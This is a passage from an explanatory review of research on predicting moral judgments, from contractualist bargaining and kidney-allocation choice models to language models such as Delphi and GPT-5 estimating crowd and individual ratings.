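Another contractualist approach is to imagine what the people affected would agree to if they could discuss the matter. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) calls this virtual bargaining. In its story, a wealthy stranger offers a man named Hank money to do something to his neighbor's property, such as painting the mailbox blue or demolishing the house. Hank can't ask the neighbor first. Under virtual bargaining, he may accept if the offer is large enough to compensate the neighbor, because the neighbor would then have agreed if asked.

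The researchers asked 100 people how much money they would want before letting someone do each of these things to their property. Another 360 people judged whether Hank could accept an offer of between $100 and $1 million or, in one version, give in to a threat to kill his son. As the model predicts, the share who approved of accepting money was higher when the offer was larger and lower when the first group wanted more compensation. A strict rule against interfering with other people's property predicts neither effect.

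A model in which people maximize total benefit predicts both, so the researchers also asked what Hank should do with the money. In a second experiment, he could accept $1 million to paint the house of a stranger named Steve. He had also read about Carol, whose house someone else had painted by mistake. Giving the money to charity would probably do the most good, but only 1.8 percent of the 163 participants chose this. Another 42.3 percent wanted Hank to accept and give some of the money to Steve alone, nobody wanted him to give it to Carol alone, and 41.7 percent wanted him to refuse. Sharing with Steve makes sense if painting the house is acceptable only under a deal that Steve would have agreed to.

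The model again fits average judgments. In the first experiment, 59.7 percent of participants rejected every case they read, as a strict rule would require. The effects of the offer and the compensation remained when the researchers analyzed only the other 123 people, so virtual bargaining describes that group's average better than a strict rule does. But approval rarely rose above 50 percent for any offer of money, so in nearly all of these cases the best guess is that a new participant will say Hank should refuse.

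Resource-rational contractualism is a theory of when people bargain in their heads and when they follow a rule. Rules save time and effort and usually give a good enough answer, so people should think harder only when a mistake would have serious consequences. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023) tested this by varying the stakes in two moral dilemmas. When the stakes were higher, people were more likely to use a more effortful method instead of a general rule. This is a result about groups, but it suggests that the same person may use different methods in different situations. To predict Ana's answer, a model would then need an estimate of how high the stakes must be before she stops relying on the rule.

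### Language models and exceptions to rules

The stories about lines and property later became a test for language models. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) presents 148 short scenarios about three rules: no cutting in line, no interfering with someone else's property, and an invented summer-camp rule against cannonballing into the pool. Small changes to a scenario determine whether breaking the rule seems acceptable. For example, 70 percent of people thought it was acceptable for a child to cannonball to escape a bee, although the camp had banned cannonballing because the noise would disturb other children.

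The researchers wrote a prompt based on contractualist theory that led InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, through several steps of reasoning before it answered. With this prompt, InstructGPT's F1 score was 6.2 percentage points higher than that of the best existing language model they tested. This was an early sign that a psychological theory could improve a language model's predictions, but a result from 2022 models is weak evidence about today's much more capable ones.

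The task was to predict the majority's answer to each scenario, not individuals' answers. The majority favored keeping the rule in 61 percent of the scenarios, so a program that always gave that answer would be 61 percent accurate.

*Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* uses a language model to extract the morally relevant features of a story and a cognitive model to predict people's judgment from those features. This could save researchers from coding every scenario by hand, and they can still inspect how the cognitive model turns the features into a prediction.

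### Sorting people by the principle they follow

The clearest example of predicting individuals by their method comes from an experiment on choices rather than judgments. In *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*, van Baar, Chang and Sanfey (2019) had 57 students play a trust game. An investor sends the student some of ten tokens, the experimenter multiplies the number sent, and the student decides how many to return. The investor believes the multiplier is always four, but the student knows it is sometimes two or six.

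Because of this difference in knowledge, principles that usually lead to the same choice lead to different ones here. A guilt-averse student wants to meet the investor's expectations, so returns half of what the investor thinks the student received. An inequity-averse student divides the actual total equally. A "moral opportunist" follows whichever of these two principles lets the student keep more tokens in that round, and a greedy student keeps everything. The table shows how many tokens each type would return after an investment of all ten.

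| Type of student | Multiplier of 2 | Multiplier of 4 | Multiplier of 6 | Number of students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity-averse | 10 | 20 | 30 | 24 |
| Moral opportunist | 10 | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Guilt-averse | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 |

The model behind the table has two parameters for each person:

U = Θ × payoff − (1 − Θ) × min(guilt + Φ, inequity − Φ)

Θ measures greed. When Φ is zero, the student minds only guilt or inequity, whichever is smaller, as an opportunist does. A negative Φ shifts the student toward avoiding guilt, and a positive Φ toward avoiding inequity. Because the parameters can take intermediate values, each of the four types covers a range of values, and many students were close to a boundary between types.

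van Baar and colleagues fitted the model to part of each student's choices and tested it on the rest. On average, it explained 86 percent of the variation in the held-out choices (r² = 0.86). This is a fit to individuals, and it shows that students were consistent within the game. Part of the high figure probably has a simpler cause, since most students return more when they receive more, whichever principle they follow. A model in which everyone is inequity-averse fitted only slightly worse, with an Akaike score 11 points higher, while a model in which everyone is greedy was 229 points higher.

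As in the fishing story, the choice of questions matters as well as their number. When the multiplier is four, three of the four types return the same amount, so even a hundred such rounds would not distinguish those three, whereas a few rounds with the other multipliers would.

It is less clear whether a person's type in one task predicts their answers in another. Inequity-averse students also scored higher than greedy and opportunistic ones on a separate test of how people divide money, which suggests some carryover between similar tasks. But the share of people who never allowed the act varied widely across the moral judgment studies: 18 percent for the fishing hook, about 60 percent for Hank's neighbor's property, and zero for leaving the line in Kwon and colleagues' study. Each study used different participants, so these figures can't show whether someone who refuses to bend one rule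 will also refuse to bend another. Testing that would require giving the same people all three tasks and using their answers to two of them to predict their answers to the third.

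## Predicting who a person would give a kidney to

Unlike the studies discussed so far, research by a group centered at Duke University has measured both how well a model predicts particular people and how consistent those people are. Participants choose between two patients who need the same kidney. Each person makes hundreds of these choices, enough for the researchers to fit a separate model to that person and still hold back about a hundred answers for testing. Kim and colleagues had only eight choices per Moral Machine visitor to learn from. Some of the kidney choices also come up again in every session, so the researchers can see how often a person's answer changes.

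These features make kidney allocation the strongest available test of how well models predict individual people's judgments. However, the participants are members of the public making hypothetical choices, and doctors or patients might answer differently.

### The same choice up to twenty times

Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies with up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of patients and chose which patient should get the only available kidney. Study One listed four features of each patient: how much life they would gain from the transplant, their child dependents, how much they drank before the diagnosis, and their serious crimes. Study Two listed five: life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant, and weight.

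Most pairs had random values, but six pairs appeared in every session, and twice per session in Study Two. The researchers designed three to get nearly everyone to agree and three to divide people. In one of the divisive pairs, Patient A is underweight, has one elderly dependent, has waited five years, and would gain 10 years of life and work 20 hours a week. Patient B is obese, has no dependents, has waited three years, and would gain 20 years of life and work 40 hours a week. The researchers switched the patients' sides and shuffled the features to make the repeats harder to notice. They analyzed only participants who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 of 30 people in Study One and 52 of 82 in Study Two. People who persist that long may be more consistent than most.

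The researchers defined a participant's stability on a repeated pair as the share of their answers that match their more common choice. Someone who picks Patient A in eight of ten sessions is 80 percent stable. Unlike retest agreement, stability directly estimates the person ceiling, though the estimate is slightly too high for the same reason as the Moral Machine lookup table. Someone who answered by flipping a coin 20 times would match their more common answer 59 percent of the time on average, rather than 50.

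For each pair of patients, the table compares stability in Study Two with the crowd ceiling, which is the share of all answers that went to the more popular patient.

| Repeated pair | Crowd ceiling | Stability (person ceiling) | Possible gain from knowing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontroversial 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% | None |
| Uncontroversial 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% | None |
| Uncontroversial 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% | None |
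| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 22.6 points |
| Controversial 2 (the pair above) | 52.9% | 86.4% | 33.5 points |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% | 16.0 points |

The majority's choice predicts Ana's answer as well as her own usual answer does on the uncontroversial pairs, but a model that uses information about her could be far more accurate on the controversial ones. The largest gap between the two ceilings is not far below the rough estimate of 40 points for the footbridge dilemma, and here both ceilings come from the same people answering the same question.

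Participants varied a great deal in how consistent their choices were. Depending on the controversial pair, 15 to 23 people chose the same patient every time, while three or four split their choices almost evenly between the two. Only five of the 52 were fully consistent on all six pairs.

Careless clicking doesn't explain the changes. Participants in Study Two had to confirm each choice and went back to correct it less than 2 percent of the time. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds on the pair above, compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual answer.

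A better explanation is that these were close calls. The researchers estimated from each participant's choices how much weight that person gave each feature, then calculated the difference between the two patients' total values. On the controversial pairs, this difference correlated positively with stability (0.43), as the logistic choice rule predicts.

### Comparing one session with another

Boerstler and colleagues also looked for inconsistency beyond the six repeated pairs. They fitted a separate random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to each session's answers. They then used it to predict the choice for every possible pair of patients and checked how often the predictions from two sessions matched. In Study Two, predictions from two sessions of the same participant matched on 79.6 percent of pairs on average, compared with 73.4 percent for two different participants.

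This small difference between people's agreement with themselves and with a stranger comes from an uneven comparison. The models of different participants learned from all of each person's sessions, whereas the models of a single participant learned from one session of at most 60 answers and so contain more error. The difference is much larger for the repeated pairs. On the divisive pair above, two answers from the same participant would match about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for two answers from different participants.

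To find out how much of the disagreement comes from fitting models to so few answers, the researchers simulated a perfectly consistent chooser. In Study Two, it picks whoever has waited longer, breaks ties by the number of dependents, and then uses the other features in a fixed order. Models fitted to this chooser's separate sessions agreed on only 88.6 percent of pairs, so more than half of the disagreement between a real participant's sessions would be expected even from a perfectly consistent person.

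Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining difference as evidence that participants change their decision-making model from session to session. Some may, but random variation in close decisions would have a similar effect. If Ana keeps the same weights all week but sometimes picks the patient she values slightly less, each session's model will be fitted to a different set of exceptions.

### Editing the features, then comparing

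In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) used these data to predict individual answers. They had 15 participants from Study One, with about 383 answers each, and 40 from Study Two, with about 330 each. For each person, they trained their models on a random 70 percent of the answers and tested them on the other 30 percent, repeating this with 20 different splits.

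Their own model has two stages, because people in an earlier study had described taking shortcuts. Some, for instance, cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. The first stage therefore edits each feature, turning its raw value into a score. The second stage adds up the scores and compares the two patients. If a_i and b_i are the values of feature i for patients A and B, and h_i is the editing rule for that feature, then

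P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ (h_i(a_i) − h_i(b_i))))

This is the logistic choice rule applied to edited features. Ordinary logistic regression is the special case in which every editing rule is linear, so each additional dependent or year of life counts as much as the one before.

Suppose Ana gives a patient 0 points for having no dependents and 1 point for having one or more. If patient A has two dependents, patient B has one, and they are otherwise identical, the two-stage model can learn that she is indifferent and predict a 50 percent chance that she chooses A. A logistic regression that gives 0.5 points per dependent predicts 62 percent. The two-stage model can also account for people who treat one feature differently depending on another, such as someone who considers the years of life gained only for patients without dependents.

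Cousins and colleagues prove that choices must fit this general form if they meet certain conditions, though the curve can be S-shaped without being logistic. Swapping the patients' positions must not affect the probability of choosing either one. The probability of choosing A over C must follow from the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C. With the logistic curve, for example, if Ana chooses A over B 73 percent of the time and B over C 73 percent of the time, she must choose A over C 88 percent of the time. The effect of changing two features at once must also follow from the effects of changing each separately, unless one of them alters how the person edits the others. Another, more technical condition is that every probability between 0 and 1 can occur.

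The table shows average test accuracy for some of the models. The last column comes from five simulated choosers that the researchers programmed to use shortcuts.

| Model, fitted to each person separately | Study One | Study Two | Simulated choosers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 89% | 88% | Not tested |
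| Support vector machine | 89% | 89% | 85% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model and logistic regression are equally accurate in Study One, and the one-point lead in Study Two amounts to about one extra correct prediction per person, since each person's test contained about a hundred answers. A second version of the two-stage model, trained with a different method, scored 90 and 89 percent, the same as logistic regression.

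The two-stage model beat logistic regression by four points on the simulated choosers, so the method can detect shortcuts when they affect enough answers. Real participants may rely on shortcuts less than the simulated choosers do, or random pairs of patients may rarely reveal them, especially in Study One, where each feature has only three possible values and a straight line is close to most editing rules. Accuracy alone doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether the fitted rules describe a person's actual reasons.

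Some people were also easier to predict than others, which the averages don't show. For one participant in Study One, the two-stage model was right 78 percent of the time, logistic regression 76 percent and a decision tree 70 percent. More flexible models did not generally do better for people like this participant. The random forest and the neural network can both represent thresholds and exceptions, but with 230 to 270 training answers per person they were no more accurate on average than a simple weighted sum.

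### Why 90 percent can't be set against the repeated pairs

Participants in Study Two gave the same answer to repeated controversial pairs 86 to 88 percent of the time, and the two-stage model was 90 percent accurate. This doesn't show that the model has reached the ceiling set by participants' own consistency, because the two figures come from different questions. Cousins and colleagues removed the six repeated pairs before fitting their models, so the 90 percent refers only to randomly generated pairs.

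The person ceiling depends on how many of the random pairs are hard. Many are easy because one patient is better on most of the features that a person cares about, but others are close calls. Suppose that people give the same answer again 99 percent of the time on easy pairs and 87 percent of the time on hard ones, as they did on the repeated pairs. If a quarter of the random pairs are hard, the ceiling is 96 percent, and the model falls 6 points short. If three-quarters are hard, the ceiling is 90 percent, and the model has reached it.

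Average stability over all six repeated pairs depends on which pairs the researchers chose, so it doesn't give the right ceiling on a model's accuracy. In Study Two it was 93.1 percent with three easy pairs and three hard ones, but it would have been about 97 percent with five easy pairs and one hard one. To measure the right ceiling, the researchers would have to repeat a random sample of the random pairs.

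The baseline is also uncertain, because Cousins and colleagues did not report how well a single model for everyone would predict each person. Participants saw different random pairs, so there is usually no majority answer to use instead. The earlier comparison between participants allows a rough estimate, since logistic regression models of two different people in Study Two agreed on 77.7 percent of pairs. If Ana's model predicts 89 percent of her answers, and its errors are unrelated to where Ben's model disagrees with it, Ben's model would predict about 72 percent of her answers. A model fitted to everyone would probably do better than Ben's.

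The two-stage model closes three-quarters of the gap between the 72 percent baseline and the 96 percent ceiling. Despite the uncertainty, knowing a person's own choices clearly improves predictions a great deal.

The researchers split the answers at random, so the training data included choices from the same sessions as the test data. The model could therefore pick up passing influences, such as Ana's mood that day. A real application would not have data from the same session, so predicting Ana's choices the following week could be harder.

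### People who change their answers and people who change their weights

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested this with a larger group. Of the 1,410 participants, they analyzed 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. The sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Each session again contained 60 pairs of patients, but the patients now differed in up to eight features, including past crimes, drinking and the chance that the body would reject the kidney.

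Six pairs appeared twice in every session. In the two easiest, one patient was better on seven features and the other on one. In the two hardest, each patient was better on four. Participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair, which implies person ceilings of 80 to 94 percent for these pairs. The true ceilings are probably somewhat lower, because someone who completed three sessions answered each pair only six times. With six answers, even a person who flipped a coin would give their more common answer 66 percent of the time on average.

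The researchers used two measures of consistency. Response stability is the same as in the earlier study: the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match their more common choice. Model stability compares the weights behind the answers. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to each session, used the models from two sessions to predict 10,000 random pairs, and corrected the rate of agreement for chance:

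model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the models from the two sessions agree on 85 percent of pairs and would agree on 50 percent by chance, model stability is 0.35/0.50, or 0.70. A score of 1 means the models make identical predictions, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance.

Someone can score high on one measure and low on the other. Ben might answer each of the six repeated pairs the same way every time while slowly giving more weight to waiting time, which would change his answers to other pairs. Ana might waver on close calls in every session without changing her weights. Keswani and colleagues divided participants into four groups by splitting them at the median of each measure.

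| Response stability | Model stability | Participants | How their choices changed over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 147 | Relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them |
| High | Low | 49 | The same, but starting from a more complex set of weights |
| Low | High | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change in their weights |
| Low | Low | 153 | Used many features and kept changing how much each one counted |

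Nearly three-quarters of the participants are in the first or last group, because the two measures correlate at 0.65. They correlate partly because each session's model learns from that session's answers. If Ana often wavers, those answers are noisier, so the model's weights vary more between sessions even if hers don't. The researchers also split participants using a score that adds up the model stability between consecutive sessions. Unless they corrected for the number of sessions, people with only three may have looked less stable than people with five because they had fewer values to add.

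### Prediction errors for stable and unstable people

Keswani and colleagues next trained a small neural network on 80 percent of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. The network gives each patient a score and predicts that the person will choose the patient with the higher score. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher on average for the least stable group than for the most stable one, and 11 points higher than for the two mixed groups. A second type of network, which predicts the choice directly, showed a similar pattern.

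Some difference of this kind is unavoidable because less consistent people have a lower person ceiling. The 16-point difference therefore doesn't show that the networks modeled the unstable group's values less accurately. To test that, the researchers would have to compare each group's error with its own person ceiling on the same kind of pairs.

The errors also grew over time. The researchers trained a network on one session of a person's answers and tested it on later sessions. For the least stable group, the error rate rose with the number of choices since training. The rise was statistically significant for networks trained on the first, third or fourth session and just short of significance for those trained on the second. According to a regression in their appendix, the error of a network trained on the first session would grow over the next four sessions by about 4 points for the least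 stable group and about 2 points for the most stable.

This is evidence that people's weights changed. If Ana's weights were fixed and she only wavered at random, a model trained on her Monday answers would be as accurate a week later as on Wednesday. But tiredness could also explain part of the increase, since participants who answered less carefully toward the end would be harder for any model to predict. Training a model on the last session and predicting the earlier ones could test this. If errors still grew with distance in time, tiredness could not be the whole explanation. A more accurate model would not settle whether a system that acts for Ana should follow her earlier or later answers.

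The error grew by 4 points over the study's roughly eight days, which is small compared with the differences between people. It could become serious if it kept growing for a year, but the study doesn't show whether it would.

### One model for everyone

For comparison, Keswani and colleagues pooled half of everyone's answers to train a single model, then tested it on the other half. They used GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and described each choice to it in text as a list of differences between the two patients. The text did not identify the participant, so the model made the same prediction for everyone who faced the same choice.

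GPT-2 made more errors than the personal networks in all four groups. Its error rate also varied less between groups, with a gap of 5 points between the least and most stable people, compared with 16 for the personal networks. One would expect this from a model of the crowd. If Ben is perfectly consistent but cares about waiting time much more than most people do, a personal model can learn this and predict him well, while a crowd model keeps getting him wrong. Personal models therefore improve predictions most for consistent people.

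The size of the advantage is uncertain, because the models differed in more than their training data. GPT-2 had to learn the task from text, while the personal networks received the features as numbers. A fairer test would compare a network trained on everyone's responses with networks of the same kind trained separately on each person's responses.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), 132 people each made 40 choices between patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. A small neural network trained on 30 choices from each person, 3,960 in all, correctly predicted 76.6 percent of the remaining ten choices per person. In a separate test, the researchers trained a network for each person on 20 of that person's choices and used it to predict the other 20. These personal networks averaged 82.4 percent accuracy.

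Training on 20 of Ana's own answers thus gave predictions about 6 percentage points more accurate than training on thousands of answers from a group that included her. The two tests did not use exactly the same questions, however, and the advantage of personal data depends on the method. Decision trees scored 77.6 percent when trained on everyone's choices and 76.6 percent when trained on 20 choices by one person. With so few answers, the benefit of learning about the individual apparently does not outweigh the loss of data.

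### Showing a language model a person's past choices

Dickerson and colleagues compared the personal networks with eight language models. They gave the language models the same 20 choices by each person, written out as text, and asked them to answer the other 20 as that person would. They also asked without showing any past choices. In a second version of the task, people and models could choose to flip a coin instead of picking a patient.

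| Predictor | No examples | 20 examples | 20 examples, coin flip allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2% | 64.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9% | 61.0% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2% | 58.0% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3% | 57.5% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 54.4% | 43.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5% | 51.0% | 42.8% |
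| Decision tree fitted to the person | Not applicable | 76.6% | 71.1% |
| Small neural network fitted to the person | Not applicable | 82.4% | 76.1% |

The examples made almost no difference on average. When participants had to pick a patient, the average accuracy of the eight language models was 58.6 percent without examples and 58.4 percent with them. Four models improved and four got worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, by nearly 6 points, but remained 18 points behind the small neural network. That network learned from the same 20 choices, so the examples contained enough information to predict a person much better than the language models did.

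The language models were also bad at predicting what people in general would choose. The network trained on everyone's answers was right about 77 percent of the time without information about who was answering, whereas no language model reached 65 percent. In other experiments, Dickerson and colleagues found that several of these models ranked the features differently from most people, for instance by giving less priority to patients with dependents. Twenty examples were apparently too few to override the models' own rankings, let alone replace them with Ana's.

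When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-3-14B, an open model, on the 3,960 choices from all participants, its accuracy on the held-out choices rose from 58.0 to 76.7 percent. That matches the accuracy of the small network trained on the same data, so a language model can learn the group's priorities from these choices. The researchers did not train a separate language model for each person.

All eight models in the table date from 2024 or 2025. Their failure is good evidence that showing a model someone's past choices doesn't guarantee predictions tailored to that person, but it is weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026.

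The coin-flip version raises a different problem, because a forced choice can hide a person's indecision. *Indecision Modeling* (2020), which collected the 132 people's choices, illustrates this with an imaginary vote. When everyone must choose, patient X beats patient Y by 10 votes to 6. When people may also vote for indecision, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5, and 7 people are undecided. If the voters' views are otherwise the same, six of those seven must have chosen X when forced to pick. Counting each undecided person as half a vote for each patient would make Y the winner.

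A model of forced choices might therefore predict that Ana will pick X but not that she would rather leave the decision to chance. Predicting indecision is harder. After training on everyone's answers, the language models began to choose the coin flip, but in more than 60 percent of those cases the person had picked a patient. The models also missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which the person chose the coin flip.

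## Predicting what a crowd thinks of everyday conduct

In the kidney studies, the researchers described each patient using a short list of features they chose. Everyday moral questions usually come as stories about relatives, friends or coworkers, and a model has to infer from the text which details matter. Most systems that attempt this learn from the judgments of crowds, either paid online workers or users of internet forums.

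Many of the stories come from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where users describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Others reply with a coded verdict such as "not the asshole." Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, sorted 369,161 of these posts into 29 types, and a post could belong to several. In 44 percent of posts, the writer had done or wanted to do something that the other person in a relationship disapproved of. Possible overreactions appeared in 36 percent and unintended harm in 23 percent. Hardly any of these dilemmas resemble the trolley problem. Commenters condemned dishonesty most. Reddit's users are younger than the general population, but a representative sample of 510 Americans reported similar dilemmas.

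### How crowd judgments become labels

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a program that judges short descriptions of everyday situations. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) report that Delphi outputs "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child.

Researchers trained Delphi on 1.7 million judgments assembled from earlier data sets. Most come from Social Chemistry, a collection of rules of thumb that annotators wrote about everyday situations, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others." The researchers split each rule into an action and a judgment, and trained Delphi to produce the judgment from the action. They also used a partly automatic procedure to reverse rules, which produced statements for Delphi to disagree with, such as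 "it is rude to protect the feelings of others." Each question in the data has one answer, with no record of how many people would agree with it.

According to the 2021 paper, Delphi predicted the correct judgment 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) explain the scoring in a later version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They showed each of 1,000 Delphi answers to three paid workers and counted it as correct if at least two found it plausible. This is easier than predicting what a person would say, because someone who thinks an act is fine may still find "it's rude" plausible. Many of the questions were probably easy too, since training on a thousandth of the data was enough for 86.9 percent accuracy.

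Delphi's training data include about 21,000 short commonsense scenarios from ETHICS, a data set that *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced to test language models on justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. Each scenario is labeled acceptable or unacceptable, and Jiang and colleagues describe the situations as unambiguous. A high score on them shows that a model can reproduce common norms, but not whether it can predict how Ana's judgments differ from Ben's.

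Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) preserved the disagreement among commenters in their dataset, *Scruples*. They collected 32,766 stories from "Am I the Asshole?" with 626,714 verdicts, and recorded how many commenters blamed the author, the other person, everybody or nobody, or asked for more information. The task is to predict both the most common verdict and the share of commenters who gave each verdict. They also paired short descriptions of actions from the stories and asked five paid workers which action in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, all five thought that telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library was worse than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

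Half of the stories have no more than about eight verdicts, so the most common one is partly a matter of chance. Lourie and colleagues therefore estimated how well a perfect model of the crowd would score. They assumed that the verdicts on story i are N_i random draws from the community's true shares, p_i, and that these shares vary between stories in a pattern, α, which they estimated from all the stories together:

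votes_i ~ Multinomial(p_i, N_i)

p_i ~ Dirichlet(α)

Suppose there are only two verdicts, and seven of eight commenters blame the author. A lookup table would put the true share at 87.5 percent. If the pattern across all stories carries as much weight as four extra votes, two for each verdict, the estimate falls to (7 + 2)/(8 + 4), or 75 percent. The researchers then averaged the perfect model's score over all plausible values of p_i. This avoids the inflated ceiling that the Moral Machine lookup table gave.

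The table shows macro F1 scores, which average the F1 score for each verdict so that rare verdicts count as much as common ones.

| Predictor | Full stories | Pairs of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw in the right proportions | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Best language model tested | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Human performance | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.71 | 0.85 |

With the random draw as the baseline, the best model's completeness is 82 percent for the pairs but only 22 percent for the stories. Lourie and colleagues conclude that the models of 2020 had learned simple moral judgments but had trouble following complicated stories. One person's view doesn't predict a divided community's judgments well, so the human score is far below the ceiling.

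### Delphi's critics and its later version

Visitors to Delphi's website soon found strange answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as acceptable, but not $15 billion. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and later visitors had to accept terms of use.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) makes a more basic objection. Jiang and colleagues had presented Delphi as a description of people's moral judgments. The paper argues that a description should include conflicting judgments, and that a system that gives a single verdict is in effect telling people what is right. Whether or not the second claim is correct, leaving out conflict is a serious problem for prediction, because a verdict of "it's rude" doesn't show whether 55 or 95 percent of people would agree.

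In the 2025 version, Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi more narrowly, as a system that predicts the judgments of American participants, mostly educated white crowdworkers. They don't endorse those judgments, and they say Delphi is not ready to guide decisions. They still defend learning from many people's examples, because it leaves less room for the researchers' own values than a list of principles would. To measure one kind of bias, they combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property." Delphi rejected 1.3 percent of these statements. Training on corrected answers to questions from the public website lowered this to 0.7 percent.

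In added comparisons with newer models, GPT-4 was right 79.5 percent of the time without examples to learn from, compared with 92.8 percent for Delphi. Some of that gap probably reflects unfamiliarity with the data set's conventions, since GPT-3 improved from 60.2 to 82.8 percent when the researchers showed it examples. The new version of Delphi also produces a single verdict, so the objection about disagreement still applies.

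### Matching the average rating

General-purpose language models soon did well without special training on moral judgments. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rate 464 scenarios from published studies on a scale from very immoral to very moral, after showing it 16 rated examples. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. It differed most from people on scenarios such as killing enemies in war, which it rated more harshly than they did.

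The researchers called this result a single anecdote and noted that language models capture average judgments better than variation between people, so each model can act as only one participant. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) replied in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that human subjects are indispensable in several ways.

A model's ratings can also contain large errors even when they correlate highly with people's ratings. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with 940 people on 60 situations, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but clearly differed from the human averages in 52 situations. The models rated bad acts as worse than people did and good acts as better.

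Grizzard's team also counted 9 different scores from one model across the 60 situations, 16 from the other and 57 in people's average ratings. This comparison is less informative because an average over hundreds of people can take almost any value, while a model that answers once tends to give round numbers.

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, tested newer models on 144 scenarios with ratings from 727 Americans. GPT-5's ratings had the highest correlation with people's, 0.97, but were not the closest to them. Its mean squared error was 1.00, which corresponds to a typical error of about one point on a scale from −4 to 4. Qwen-3-32B, a much smaller open model, had a mean squared error of 0.57, which corresponds to a typical error of about three-quarters of a point.

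When the researchers randomly split the participants into two halves, the halves' average ratings of a scenario differed by 0.23 points on average. That difference was statistically significant every time, so a significant gap between a model and people doesn't show that the model has failed. But typical errors of 0.75 to 1 point are still roughly three to four times the difference expected between two groups of people.

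*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports a similar fit for GPT-4.5, which explained 89 percent of the variation in average ratings of how appropriate 555 everyday acts were. The title refers to predicting the group's view, where a model has an advantage over people with views of their own. Suppose an act has an average rating of 2, Ana rates it 4 and a model outputs 2.5. The model is much closer to the average than Ana is, but it misses Ana's rating by 1.5 points.

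Another dispute is whether the models' ratings still match people's when small wording changes alter a scenario's meaning. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder and colleagues made such changes to 30 of the original scenarios and found that the ratings no longer matched. The 2026 paper replies that some of the new scenarios made little sense, such as one in which someone rescues a tree from an injured kitten. Half of its own 144 scenarios were reworded to change their meaning. Correlations for these ranged from 0.89 to 0.95, compared with 0.97 to 0.98 for the originals, and the models' errors were not significantly larger. This is good evidence that the models had not simply memorized published ratings.

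The fit is weaker outside the United States. On 36 survey questions about family values in 32 countries, GPT-4.1's estimates correlated at 0.60 with the countries' average answers. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which language models overestimated the moral concerns of Western countries and underestimated those of others. Individual answers were harder to predict than national averages. Llama 3.3's estimates of the national averages correlated at 0.50 with the real ones, but when Dillion and colleagues used demographic details to have it answer as particular respondents, its answers correlated at only 0.28 with those people's.

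### When the crowd is divided

Researchers first tried to predict how opinion divides by asking a model the same question many times and treating its answers as a sample of people. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) reports an attempt to repeat 14 psychology studies this way with GPT-3.5. Six of them could not be analyzed because the model gave nearly the same answer every time, including to questions about politics and moral philosophy.

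In a 2026 study, Dillion and colleagues asked language models about a group's ratings, requesting either the share of people who would choose each rating or the average and the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings vary. Both methods generally came closer to the real distribution than 500 repeated answers did, although the best method depended on the model. Language models therefore have some information about disagreement that their own answers don't show.

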